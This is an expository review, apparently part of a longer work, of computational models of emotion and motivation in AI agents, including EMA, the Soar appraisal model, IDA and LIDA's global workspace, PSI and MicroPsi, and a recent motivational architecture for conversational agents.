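The sergeant's speech recogniser had a vocabulary of a few hundred words and a grammar that allowed 16,000 utterances. His voice could produce just over 1,000 words. Programmers wrote his knowledge of the situation by hand, covering about 40 tasks and 150 properties of the simulated world.

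The story made it easier for the sergeant to get by with so little knowledge. Swartout and colleagues argue that people from the same culture, placed in the same vivid situation, will respond in only a handful of ways, and they say that limited testing supported this. The team designed the situation so that a lieutenant was unlikely to ask the sergeant about anything he couldn't discuss.

The descriptions of the system explain how it handled recognition errors, but not how often they occurred. When the recogniser or parser made an error, the agent tried to fill gaps in the frame from its own knowledge of the situation. If it couldn't, it continued with an incomplete interpretation.

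The first testers were of limited use because some didn't know the army and often failed for lack of any idea what a lieutenant should do, and others did well partly because they already knew the scenario. By 2004, fifteen cadets from West Point and officer training programmes had tried the system, and most rated the characters' behaviour as quite natural. This is encouraging but weak evidence for EMA, since the cadets had no version without emotions for comparison.

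Such a comparison seems to matter because people in a tense scene will evidently see emotion where the program has computed none. Slow software sometimes caused long pauses before a character answered, and trainees took them for emotional turmoil and wondered what the character was hiding. Psychiatrists had similarly read meaning into RANDOM-PARRY's random replies.

The team then adapted its virtual humans to a negotiation scenario, in which a trainee captain tries to persuade a relief doctor to move his clinic. The first version took about 90 days and reused roughly 80% of the general code, which is good evidence that planning, dialogue and appraisal did not depend on the Bosnian story. The new scenario still needed its own artwork and hand-written task models.

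Some of the institute's later characters needed much less of this machinery. Ada and Grace, virtual guides at the Museum of Science in Boston, used a statistical program to match each visitor's question to a prepared answer. Writing answers is much easier than describing a world of tasks, causes and utilities. But the guides had no plans to reason about, so they could not negotiate as the sergeant could. In this respect they were closer to PARRY, though their matching was far better.

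### Do the steps of thought need appraisals?

EMA makes its appraisals by inspecting a plan that other parts of the agent have made. The Michigan group wanted to connect appraisal more closely to those parts. Marinier and Laird's *Toward a Comprehensive Computational Model of Emotions and Feelings* (2004) introduced Soar-Emote, which combined EMA's appraisal and coping with Damasio's view that an emotion changes the body and a feeling is the perception of that change.

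Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, largely set the body aside and started from a control cycle that Newell had proposed for simple, immediate behaviour. Its steps are Perceive, Encode, Attend, Comprehend, Tasking, Intend, Decode and Motor. In Newell's example, a person watches two lights and presses the matching button when one comes on. Newell specified what the steps do, but not exactly what information passes between them. Marinier and colleagues claim that this information consists of appraisals:

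| Step | What happens in the task | Appraisals produced or used |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive and Encode | The agent registers the light and its bearing on the task | Produce suddenness, unpredictability, pleasantness and relevance to the goal |
| Attend | It selects one thing to process | Uses those four |
| Comprehend | It compares the light with what it predicted | Produces cause, helpfulness to the goal, control, power and any mismatch with the prediction |
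| Intend | It chooses a button and predicts that the light will go off | Uses the assessment from Comprehend and produces the probability of the predicted outcome |
| Decode and Motor | It presses the button | None |

Tasking, which sets or changes the goal, happens before the light comes on and again at the end. The model implements eleven of the sixteen appraisals in the psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory. It leaves out urgency, unfamiliarity, the ability to adjust to an outcome, whether an event fits one's own standards, and whether it fits society's.

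The argument is persuasive about attention, because an agent that can process only one thing at a time needs some basis for choosing, and suddenness and relevance are sensible ones. It also predicts that some appraisals must come before others, since an agent can't judge whether an event fits its expectations before attending to it. Marinier and colleagues contrast this with programs that compute an emotion in a separate module, whose method could be changed without affecting the rest of the program.

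The argument is weaker as a case for emotion. It shows that an agent needs to know what is relevant and what it expected, but a designer could supply that knowledge without calling it appraisal or combining it into an emotion. Emotion needs some further function, and in this model it has one only after the agent combines it with a mood.

### Why an expected light causes no joy

The model combines the appraisals into an intensity between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability the agent gave to its prediction, and *D* the mismatch between the prediction and what happened, from 0 to 1. Then

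intensity = [(1 − *P*)(1 − *D*) + *P* × *D*] × average strength of the other numerical appraisals

The bracketed term measures surprise, which is high when a confident prediction fails or an unlikely one comes true. The published equation also halves the appraisals that can be negative before averaging them, but the worked example with the lights does not.

In that example the agent is certain that a light will come on, and every relevant appraisal has the maximum value of 1. When the light appears, the agent has not yet compared it with the prediction, so the model leaves out *D* and multiplies the average by *P* alone. The intensity is 1, and the emotion corresponds to joy. Comprehend then confirms the prediction, *D* becomes 0, and the intensity drops to 0. In Soar this takes around 50 milliseconds. If the agent presses the button and the light stays on, the mismatch is 1 and the light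 is now an obstacle to the goal. The agent then has a lasting negative emotion, also with an intensity of 1.

In EMA, by contrast, intensity is greatest when an outcome is certain. Both rules give odd results in some cases. Under EMA's formula, good news that somebody has expected for months brings as much joy as the same news would as a surprise. In the Michigan model, a dreaded event that happens exactly as the agent was sure it would causes no emotion, yet people grieve over deaths they have long expected.

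Marinier and colleagues criticised multiplication because a single zero can cancel all the other values. Their own surprise factor also lets one value cancel another. If the agent gives its prediction an even chance of being right, the factor is 0.5 whatever the outcome.

### Emotion, mood and feeling

In the model, an emotion is the set of appraisals for whatever the agent is attending to now, so there is only one at a time. A mood is a running record of past emotions in the same format. Its values all start at zero. Each cycle, they move 10% of the way towards the current emotion and also fade by 1%. If an appraisal stayed at 1, its value in the mood would reach about 0.6 after ten cycles.

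The agent perceives a feeling, which combines its emotion and mood. The model combines them separately for each appraisal. Small values nearly add together, large ones give a result closer to the larger of the two, and equal values of opposite sign cancel out. A setback therefore feels milder to an agent when things have been going well.

The model uses no words such as "joy" internally, so Marinier and colleagues labeled each feeling afterwards with whichever of Scherer's typical emotions it most resembled. Mixing separate appraisals can lead to unexpected labels. For example, a joyful emotion in an anxious mood can produce a feeling closest to displeasure or disgust. The researchers suggested this might explain why people are sometimes confused about their feelings, but had not tested the idea.

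### Five mazes and when to give up

To test whether feelings could guide behaviour, the group put an agent in a Pac-Man-like maze. It could sense only the four neighbouring squares, and it estimated its distance from the goal without allowing for walls. It chose which direction to attend to at random, favouring the more striking ones. When every open direction led away from the goal, it set itself the subtask of getting round the obstacle.

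During a subtask, the agent could also give up if its current feeling was negative, and the chance of this rose exponentially with the feeling's intensity. If the agent was no closer to the goal than it had been at an earlier subtask, it appraised its situation less favourably. The group ran 1,000 trials in each of five mazes. In the first four, the goal was 44 moves away, and in the fifth it was impossible to reach.

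| Maze | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Open path | Always reached the goal |
| Same path lined with walls | Always reached it, but took longer because the walls drew its attention |
| One obstacle | Sometimes gave up |
| Several obstacles | Sometimes gave up, after longer than with one obstacle |
| No route to the goal | Always gave up, slightly sooner than with several obstacles |

Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the impossible maze. In mazes where the agent sometimes gave up, its feelings were mostly positive during successful runs and almost evenly split between positive and negative during failed ones. The differences in time and success rate between mazes were statistically significant.

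These results show that the parts work together as intended and that the agent can abandon a hopeless task. Simon described this behavior in 1967 as stopping through discouragement. Marinier and colleagues accept that a program could give up without emotions, and they did not compare the agent with one that simply counted failed attempts. It is also less impressive that the agent always gave up in the fifth maze, since it had no other way to finish.

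### Feeling as a reward

Marinier's thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), explores emotion as an intrinsic reward for reinforcement learning, one that the agent generates for itself. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to reward. If the only reward is at the end of a maze, the agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Appraisals are available at every step, so they can indicate progress long before the agent reaches the end. The thesis also extends the method so that the agent automatically sets how fast it learns and how often it explores.

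Such a reward uses the same appraisals across many tasks, so a designer need not invent a new scoring system for each maze. But it can mislead the agent if the appraisals are wrong. In the 2009 mazes, the agent's estimate of distance ignored walls, so a dead end pointing towards the goal would look like progress, and an agent rewarded for feeling good could at first learn to prefer it. A later failure has to produce a strong enough negative feeling to correct the preference.

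*Learning by Appraising* describes a related method that uses four dimensions from appraisal theories as separate components of the reward. Each component evaluates a different aspect of the agent's history with an environment it can only partly perceive. A designer can weight the components differently to find which mixture helps the agent most in a given environment.

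## IDA and LIDA: feelings in a global workspace

The Michigan model treats emotion as a set of judgements about whatever the agent is attending to. Stan Franklin and his group at the University of Memphis focused more on how something wins attention. They built on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness, in which many small processes compete to send a message to the whole mind. They designed a program called IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) to find new jobs for US Navy sailors and negotiate with them by e-mail, and tested it with Navy personnel officers playing the sailors. The group later extended this working program into LIDA, a general architecture that adds learning and gives feelings a part in deciding what wins attention. LIDA's feelings existed mainly as a design.

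### A job near San Diego

When a sailor's tour of duty ends, the Navy has to find the sailor a new post. About 280 personnel officers, called detailers, did this work. Franklin's group designed IDA to replace the detailers for one community of sailors, the aircraft technicians.

*IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* (Franklin, 2003) gives the example of a sailor who writes that his tour is nearly over and asks for something in the San Diego area. Franklin describes the steps that follow in a fuller account, *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*. IDA picks out the sailor's name, social security number, pay grade and any preferences. It fetches his personnel record and searches the Navy's list of open jobs, keeping only those that meet certain fixed requirements.

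IDA then gives each remaining job a fitness score:

fitness = *w₁f₁* + *w₂f₂* + … + *wₙfₙ*

Each *f* measures how well the job suits this sailor on one factor, such as moving costs, his own wishes, or the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty. Each *w* is the importance of that factor. IDA has to take account of about sixty Navy policies, so a shore job in San Diego could score well on the sailor's wishes but lose more on policy if he was due to go to sea.

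IDA starts with the best-fitting job and works out a timetable of leave, travel and any training. The "gap" is zero if the sailor would arrive within the time allowed, and it grows by one for each month outside that time. If the gap is too large, IDA tries another departure date, and after several failures it may drop the job.

Several small processes with different priorities then propose jobs. One that gives most weight to low moving costs might propose the second job on the list. If no other process objects or proposes a different job within a set time, IDA marks that job as one to offer. To prevent endless disagreement, each repeated proposal is weaker than the last, and the waiting time gets shorter. IDA then writes to offer the sailor the job.

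In Franklin's example, the sailor asks for a job at a Marine base instead. IDA refuses because he must go to sea, but lets him wait two weeks for the next list. He finally accepts a job on a ship based in San Diego. The negotiation takes about a dozen e-mails over a couple of months. If the two sides can't agree, IDA assigns a job anyway.

### Reading a few dozen kinds of message

IDA read e-mail with codelets instead of a full grammar. A codelet is a small piece of code that does one task when particular conditions hold. Some codelets recognised particular pieces of text. Others used templates and a network of knowledge about Navy jobs to check whether those pieces formed a known type of message.

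This was possible because IDA had to handle only a few dozen types of message, each with fairly predictable content. PARRY's failures to understand could pass for paranoia, but IDA depended on sailors having little reason to write about anything except jobs, places, training and dates. Franklin thought the same technology could do the work of travel agents, loan officers and customer service staff, but acknowledged that gathering and encoding the knowledge for each would be a considerable chore.

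### Baars's theatre

In global workspace theory, which Baars set out in 1988, the mind consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, almost always unconsciously, and communicate little with each other. Some of them form coalitions, which compete for a workspace of limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the winning coalition's message to all the other processes, and any that can help with the current situation join in. Baars compares this to a dark theatre where a spotlight picks out one spot on the stage.

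The broadcast addresses the problem of relevance, which is how to find the processes that can help with a new difficulty. Every process receives the message, so the sender doesn't have to identify the useful ones in advance. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) contrasts this with a pairwise design, in which modules send messages directly to one another. In that design, a hundred modules would need 9,900 one-way links for each to reach all the others.

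In IDA, attention codelets watch working memory for new or problematic situations. When one finds such a situation, it gathers the codelets that carry the relevant information into a coalition. Coalitions compete, and IDA broadcasts the contents of the strongest one to every codelet. Some codelets respond by activating possible behaviours, which also receive activation from IDA's built-in drives. IDA carries out the behaviour with the highest activation if that activation exceeds a threshold and the behaviour's preconditions hold.

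IDA calculates even the fitness score this way, one term at a time. A broadcast prompts codelets to calculate a value and write it to working memory, which leads to the next broadcast. An ordinary program would calculate the whole sum in one step, but IDA's slower method served Franklin's other aim of modeling human thinking.

Franklin called such programs "conscious", in quotation marks, meaning that they have a mechanism that does what consciousness does in Baars's theory. The Memphis group did not claim that the programs have experiences.

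### Detailers in the role of sailors

The group tested IDA with human detailers who played the part of sailors. Franklin reports that the detailers were satisfied and, as they watched IDA work, typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." Their approval is useful evidence because they knew the job, but Franklin gives no figures for how often IDA and a detailer would have chosen the same post, or how often IDA misread a message. Such figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, since Kelemen, Franklin and Liang describe detailers' decisions as subjective in *Learning High Quality Decisions with Neural Networks in "Conscious" Software Agents*. They tried using neural networks to help IDA's job-matching module learn good decisions over time.

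IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. The group had planned to add that step and then adapt IDA to each community of sailors. But two years into the five-year project, the Navy asked for a different system, in which each of more than 300,000 sailors would have a personal agent. These agents would negotiate with agents representing the Navy's commands, and a broker agent would check each agreement against Navy policy. The group finished IDA as a basis for this system, so Franklin could not report any exchanges with sailors who were really looking for a post.

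*A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, a later account by Franklin, Madl and colleagues, adds that the Navy tested and accepted IDA and that a commercial firm was hired to adapt it for the web. It does not report that sailors ever used IDA.

### Ten moments a second

LIDA turns IDA's mechanism into a general cycle of understanding, attention and action. For example, in the understanding phase, a thirsty agent near a glass of water recognises the glass and its own thirst, retrieves related memories, and combines all of these in working memory into a model of the current situation. In the attention phase, attention codelets form coalitions from parts of this model, and LIDA broadcasts the strongest one. In the action phase, the broadcast activates stored schemes, each pairing a context and an action with an expected result, and the agent selects one, such as reaching for the glass.

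A coalition's strength depends on how active its contents are, how well they match what its codelet searches for, and how often that codelet has succeeded. After an especially strong broadcast, new coalitions are weaker for a while. The competition starts when one coalition is strong enough, when the coalitions' combined strength is high enough, when no new coalition has arrived for some time, or when too long has passed since the last broadcast.

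Franklin and his co-authors estimate that a cycle takes 200 to 500 milliseconds in people. Each cycle can start before the previous one ends, so there may be five to ten a second. Broadcasts and choices of action happen one at a time, while everything else runs in parallel. This is close to Simon's view that the mind is serial only where attention is the bottleneck. In Soar, any rule can match anything in working memory, whereas LIDA's schemes respond only to what has been broadcast.

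Longer deliberation takes many cycles and works much like IDA's choice of a job. The thought "let's have a beer" becomes a goal if no objection is broadcast before a timer runs out. The objection "it's too early" stops the timer, the reply "it's not that early" restarts it, and the alternative "let's drink water" starts another timer.

### Learning from every broadcast

IDA did not learn, but in LIDA almost every memory system can learn from each broadcast, either by storing something new or by strengthening something it already holds. The agent stores new items very readily, and most of them fade unless later broadcasts reinforce them. Attention codelets can also become stronger when their coalitions win, so the agent learns what to attend to.

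LIDA has a separate memory for recent events, which lasts a few hours or a day. Franklin and his co-authors give the example of someone who parks in the same garage every day. The garage stays the same but the space changes, so a long-term memory of all those days would mix up the spaces. Events that have not faded from the short-lived memory later move into long-term memory.

The group claims that people learn nothing significant without consciousness. It attributes reports of subliminal learning to priming, a brief effect it considers too limited to count. The design does not require such a strong claim, since a program could use broadcasts for learning even if people sometimes learn without them.

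### What feelings are meant to do

*LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2014) describes a feeling as an item in the memory that the agent uses to recognise things. Each feeling is either always positive or always negative, and its activation represents its current strength. Feelings include thirst and pain as well as emotions, which are feelings about something, such as fear of an approaching truck. Appraisal codelets attach an emotion to an event after assessing the event's relevance and implications, the agent's ability to cope, and how well the event fits the agent's own standards and those of its group. The Michigan model had left out both kinds of standard.

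Feelings have three effects in this design. A feeling adds its activation to any coalition that contains it, so a frightening truck is more likely to win the competition for broadcast than a parked one. If the feeling is also part of a scheme's context, it makes that scheme's action more likely. Feelings also affect how strongly the agent learns from an event. Learning improves with arousal up to a point, then gets worse.

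Franklin and colleagues argue that feelings are more flexible than rules that specify what to do in each situation. A hungry agent can seek anything it has learned will satisfy hunger, and fear of one thing can carry over to similar things. They also suggest that their network could account for more of what influences an emotion's intensity than a formula like EMA's, but they call this speculative because they had not yet built the network.

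### What ran

The tutorial lists which parts of LIDA existed as software when it was written. This table gives the main ones:

| Status in LIDA's software | Parts |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Global workspace, working memory, memory for events and facts, memory for actions, action selection |
| Partly implemented | Perception, attention codelets, learning, carrying out movements |
| Not implemented | Emotions and appraisal, alarms that bypass the broadcast, deliberate decisions |

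IDA already had a way of making deliberate decisions, but the group had not rebuilt it in LIDA. They had also designed a role for emotion in IDA's decisions, but in 2003 they still lacked the resources to code and test it.

The LIDA agents that did run reproduced psychology experiments. One pressed a button when a light turned green, and its cycle averaged 283 milliseconds. The researchers had set the length of each phase of the cycle from brain research, so the result shows that those estimates are consistent with each other but doesn't independently confirm them. Another agent had to spot two letters in a rapid stream of digits. Like people, it tended to miss the second letter if a digit came between them and the gap was short. That result depends on assuming that attention takes about 400 milliseconds to recover.

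A third agent had to report whether a target appeared on the left or the right. It took 360 milliseconds when a coloured cue had just appeared on the same side and 380 when the cue had been on the other, similar to the human results. This agent learned from its broadcasts, but none of the three used language or had feelings.

Two later projects worked on the missing parts. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) presented a motivation system for LIDA that covers alarms, appraisal, attraction and aversion, and planning. In *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition* (2023), which appeared the year Franklin died, Kugele combined LIDA with neural networks that learn to recognise images. He tested agents on choosing between slot machines and on rotating shapes mentally. The slot-machine agent learned how strongly different things should attract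 it, so part of LIDA's motivation was running by then.

### Workspaces in language models

Recent work on global workspaces mostly uses language models. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) proposes a workspace for groups of language-model agents. In many such groups, each agent has to keep checking a shared memory to decide what to do. A workspace instead sends selected information to all the agents. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system whose health monitors compete and broadcast in the same way. It traces this pattern to LIDA but uses it only as an engineering technique.

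A network with a built-in workspace may not use it as the theory describes. To test this, He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models in which one module reads who holds each object, another reads where each person is, and the two can communicate only through the workspace. In one story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers asked where the football was, but replaced the first module's message with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A model that ignores the message should answer "room", and one that passes on the other story's answer should say "kitchen". Only a model that combines the message with the second module's information about where Bill is should say "hospital".

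Across many such cases, the models gave the combined answer 97% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the message was left unchanged. Another workspace model hardly used its broadcast. Two more differed only in their training data, but one combined information while the other just passed answers on. Programmers decided what each codelet in IDA would do with a broadcast, whereas researchers have to find out what a trained network does with one.

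Something like a workspace can also develop without anyone designing it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across many contexts. They found a small, changing set of concepts that the model could report and reason with. When they suppressed these concepts, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They do not claim the model has the full architecture of Baars's theory. It has no clearly separate input processors, and information does not loop back to earlier stages as it does in the brain. They saw some competition between concepts but could not tell whether it resembles the sharp competition the theory describes.

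## PSI, OpenPsi and CLARION: goals that arise from needs

Most of the programs described so far pursued goals that people had written for them, such as filling Navy posts (IDA) or flying missions (TacAir-Soar). *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) identifies the origin of goals as what task-oriented architectures specify least. Simon had described how goals could arise from drives in 1967 but had not implemented the idea. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg in Germany implemented a similar idea in a program called PSI, in which all behaviour serves some need. Joscha Bach reworked PSI as an AI architecture, MicroPsi, and Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project adapted it as OpenPsi. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, Ron Sun developed CLARION, which also derives goals from drives but divides the mind into implicit and explicit levels.

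### Needs as leaky tanks

PSI stands for person-system interaction. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), a later simulation with PSI agents, compares each need to a leaky tank with a current level and a set level. When the levels differ, the agent acts to reduce the difference.

*PSI* (2013) describes five basic human needs, including the bodily needs for food, drink and freedom from pain. People also need attachment to others, certainty about their surroundings, and competence, meaning the ability to deal with challenges. The agent can also tell from its certainty and competence how predictable the world is and how well it is coping.

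*Das Leben von Ψ*, by Dörner, Schaub and Detje, describes an early version of the program in a landscape of 45 places. Each place combined a few features, such as a pond or a cave in the middle and perhaps a hazelnut bush to one side. The program saw the landscape in black and white and recognised objects as combinations of elementary patterns.

PSI theory came out of psychology and had little effect on how computer scientists thought about agents, according to the MicroPsi project's page, *From Artificial Intelligence to Artificial Consciousness*. Bach began work on MicroPsi in 2003 to state the theory more formally and extend its account of memory and attention. His agents store plans, perceptions and control structures in one kind of network. Bach, Bauer and Vuine explain that a node can have meaning by itself or only as part of a pattern of active nodes.

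MicroPsi sorts needs into physiological, social and cognitive. Smiles and praise satisfy the social need for affiliation, and frowns frustrate it. The cognitive needs include competence, exploration (which reduces uncertainty) and a liking for elegant structure. All the needs act at once, each with its own weight. Bach rejects the idea that people must satisfy bodily needs before social ones matter.

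Each need also has a rate of decay, and other settings determine how much a success adds and a failure subtracts. Different values give agents different personalities. For example, an agent whose affiliation level falls quickly will keep seeking attention. Bach suggests that procrastination may work in a related way. Someone who fails at a hard task, or expects to, loses some of their sense of competence and can restore it by switching to an easy task.

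### From an urge to a plan, in numbers

Suppose a MicroPsi agent controls a small robot that needs water and fuel. Both levels run from 0, where the robot breaks down, to a target of 1. The urge for each is

urge = weight × |target level − current level|

Urgency is the same gap divided by the distance from the target to the point of breakdown. If both weights are 1, fuel at 0.4 and water at 0.7 give urges of 0.6 and 0.3, so the robot heads for a hazelnut bush, whose nuts it can burn.

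On the way, the water level falls to 0.3 while the fuel level hardly changes. The urge for water is now 0.7, but the robot keeps searching for fuel because MicroPsi subtracts a selection threshold from any competing motive. With a threshold of 0.2, the urge for water counts as only 0.5. Without the threshold, a robot with two similar urges might alternate between them and satisfy neither. When water drops to 0.15, its urge rises to 0.85 and counts as 0.65, which is enough to displace the search for fuel.

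The robot also has to know what would help, and it learns this from experience. A rise in a need's level produces a pleasure signal, which strengthens the link between the urge and whatever the robot was doing or perceiving. A sudden fall produces a displeasure signal, which marks something to avoid. In this case the links lead to memories of a nearby pond and a distant spring. The agent looks for a series of actions that would reach each one. An urge combined with a goal and a plan is a motive, and the agent pursues the strongest:

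strength = expected reward × urgency × chance of success ÷ cost

The chance of success is the agent's competence at this particular task plus its general competence. With some made-up values, the two motives compare like this:

| | Pond | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Urgency | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance of success | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| Cost | 2 | 6 |
| Strength | 0.13 | 0.10 |

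The robot tries the pond and gets stuck in the mud. Suppose this lowers its competence with the pond from 0.3 to 0.1 and its general competence from 0.2 to 0.1. Its estimated chance of success is now 0.2 at the pond and 0.8 at the spring. If urgency is unchanged, the strengths become 0.05 and 0.09, so the robot sets off for the spring. The drop in general competence also slightly lowers its estimated chance of success at everything else it might try. The sum of the two competences is a crude estimate of probability, since it can exceed 1.

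If the robot had found no route to water, it would have given up for the moment, and its need for exploration would have grown. Thinking can change a MicroPsi agent's goals and expectations but not its needs, so the robot could not have decided that water matters less, as EMA's Dr Tom might have.

### Emotion as a pattern of settings

A modulator changes how an agent thinks without changing what it wants. MicroPsi has six:

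| Modulator | What it sets | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | Rises with the strength and urgency of all needs |
| Resolution level | Amount of detail in perception and planning | Rises with the strength of the current motive, falls with its urgency |
| Selection threshold | How hard it is to displace the current motive | Rises with that motive's strength and urgency, falls when general competence is low |
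| Securing rate | How often the agent checks its surroundings | Rises with uncertainty and low competence, falls when the current motive is strong and urgent |
| Valence | How good or bad the situation is | Pleasure raises it, displeasure and unmet urges lower it |
| Aggression | Whether to approach or withdraw | Rises when something blocks an important motive, falls when competence is low |

After the failure at the pond, the robot's valence is negative, its arousal is high and its competence is low. If it is reacting to the prospect of breaking down, an observer could reasonably call this fear. If another robot were blocking the spring and competence were still high, the pattern would be closer to anger. Bach and colleagues describe basic emotions as emerging from such configurations, which determine how the agent thinks. No part of the program computes fear or anger. Joy, for example,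 is positive valence with high arousal, and bliss is positive valence with low arousal.

The account works best for emotions that aren't about anything in particular. Fear and anger have objects, so the agent must also identify the event it dreads or the individual who got in its way. That judgement is an appraisal, even if it comes from ordinary perception and memory.

The emotion labels are also fairly loose. In *Should successful agents have Emotions?*, Dörner and Starker write that when PSI suddenly loses competence, its arousal jumps and its resolution level drops, so it recalls only some of its options, plans roughly and acts fast. They say this could be described as anger. In MicroPsi, by contrast, low competence reduces aggression and moves the agent towards fear.

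### The island with and without emotion

Dörner and Starker tested PSI on a computer game in which a player looks after a robot on an island. The robot runs on a steam engine, so it needs water as well as fuel such as hazelnuts or sunflower seeds. The player has to explore, keep the robot from damage and collect as many nuggets as possible. Twenty people played for two hours, and 20 PSI agents played for an equivalent time. The agents differed in "personality", for example in how steeply their arousal rose when a need grew.

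The researchers compared eight measures, including places visited, breakdowns and nuggets found. The average profiles looked similar, and the canonical correlation between agents and people was .88. An ordinary correlation of .88 would be more impressive, because canonical correlation weights the measures to make the two sets agree as closely as possible. The researchers also don't explain how they paired agents with people for the calculation.

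The second comparison bears more directly on emotion. Dörner and Starker fixed arousal and the resolution level at medium values in the same 20 agents. The agents still had needs and pursued them, but their thinking no longer adapted in these two respects. Agents with working modulators collected far more nuggets (*t* = 14.62) and broke down less often (*t* = −7.96). They also handled more objects successfully and visited fewer places. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant. Hille had earlier made the same change to a forerunner of PSI and found that the emotional version generally did better.

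This test is good evidence that adjusting arousal and detail to the situation helps on the island, and IBM's Joshua Blue never had one like it. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the fixed medium values used for comparison may suit the island badly, and Dörner and Starker did not look for the best fixed values.

MicroPsi has weaker support of this kind. Frank Ritter, who edited the series that published Bach's *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, described the book's models as theoretical explorations and said that Bach did not present them as validated models of human thinking.

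### From video games to conversation

OpenCog is an open-source project that aims to build general AI. *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013) formalised part of Dörner's theory for OpenCog and applied the result in video games. Cai had already explored the same model in his doctoral thesis, using simple virtual agents in a three-dimensional world. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes OpenCog's successor, calls this approach crude and oversimplified in some ways. But it considers the approach an adequate explanation of how emotions relate to the rest of a mind, and a way to give machines rough counterparts of human emotions where that is desirable.

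*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, June 2026) proposed replacing the bodily needs with needs that arise in conversation. The agent tracks its competence, its uncertainty, and whether it is staying within legitimate bounds. Its other needs include affiliation, nurturing the user, and affinity (the quality of its contact with this particular person). Each need is a stored number that lasts from one turn to the next, whereas some agents have desires only as text in a prompt. The agent tries to keep each number within a range instead of maximising it, since an agent that maximised nurturing would constantly intrude on users.

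The strength of each urge is

*uᵢ* = *ωᵢ* × *φᵢ*(*tᵢ* − *nᵢ*)

Here *tᵢ* is the target for need *i*, *ωᵢ* is its weight, and *φᵢ* is a curve that makes large gaps count disproportionately. The formula makes sense only if *nᵢ* is the need's current level, although Mikeda and Goertzel call it a deficit. They do not specify the exact curve. With one common S-shaped curve centred on a gap of 0.5, 1/(1 + e^(−10(gap − 0.5))), a gap of 0.2 gives an unweighted urge of about 0.05, and a gap of 0.8 gives one of about 0.95, roughly 20 times as strong.

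Their cycle has ten stages. They illustrate most of them with a meditation guide called CompanionAgent, whose student begins a session in distress:

| Stage | What happens | With the distressed student |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Encodes the user's turn, the context and memories | Finds signs of distress and recalls recent sessions |
| 2. Need estimation | Measures gaps and derives urges | Nurturing, affinity and competence become pressing |
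| 3. Modulation | Sets the style of thinking | High arousal, attention turned outwards, more detail |
| 4. Feeling | Summarises needs and modulators | Concern |
| 5. Appraisal | Interprets the situation given those settings | Tags it as distress and an emotional opening |
| 6. Candidates | Lists possible acts | Empathise, guide breathing, stay silent and others |
| 7. Selection | Combines a fast and a slow evaluation | Empathise, then guide breathing |
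| 8. Execution | Carries out the act | Sends the act to the relevant skill |
| 9. Evaluation | Compares the result with what the agent expected, and learns | Records a success, something like relief |
| 10. Blending | Moves the motivational state part of the way to its new value | Limits the change from one cycle to the next |

In stage 7, the fast evaluation favours whatever serves the most pressing need, and its weight increases with urgency and arousal. The slow evaluation scores each act against all the goals. For each goal, it takes the geometric mean of the points in the act's favour, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 instead of the average of 0.5. It then multiplies the result by one minus each objection, so a safety objection of 0.95 reduces an act's score to a twentieth.

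A second example, ResearchAgent, receives a vague request to summarise the literature on memory and sleep. It asks a clarifying question before it searches, because this reduces its uncertainty and avoids a long search in the wrong direction.

### Feelings before, emotions after

Mikeda and Goertzel distinguish feelings from emotions, which most theories treat as the same thing. A feeling occurs before the agent acts and is a label for its current combination of needs and modulators. An emotion occurs afterwards and is a classification of the outcome, based on whether it was a success, who caused it and how the agent's needs changed compared with what it expected. In the example, concern is a feeling and relief is an emotion.

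Emotions have a clear use in this distinction, since the outcome label drives learning, but the use of feelings is harder to see. Mikeda and Goertzel write that feelings prepare the decision, but none of their equations for appraisal, candidates or scoring has the feeling as an input. The modulators affect those steps directly. A feeling seems to be a summary for people inspecting the agent, which may be worth having but is a smaller role than the one they describe. Their terms also differ from ordinary usage, in which fear of something that hasn't happened yet is an emotion.

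### MetaMo's stability condition

An agent whose motives depend on conversation might be easy to destabilise. A rude remark could raise an urge that leads to a worse reply, which provokes another rude remark. To prevent this, Mikeda and Goertzel rely on MetaMo, a mathematical framework for motivation. MetaMo treats goals and modulators as a single state and puts two goals above the ordinary ones: individuation, which favours keeping the agent's identity and limits stable, and transcendence, which favours exploration and change.

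The stability condition concerns two versions of the agent that start in slightly different states. After each cycle of appraisal and decision, the difference between them must be at most a fixed fraction of its previous size, plus a small allowance. If the fraction is 0.8 and the allowance is negligible, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 in ten cycles, so small disturbances die away.

Nobody has shown that the proposed agent meets this condition. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematical link between MetaMo and their scoring rule. The blending in stage 10 limits how far the state can move in one cycle, but two slightly different states could still move in different directions. Choosing a single act adds another difficulty, because a tiny difference in scores can determine whether the agent speaks or stays silent.

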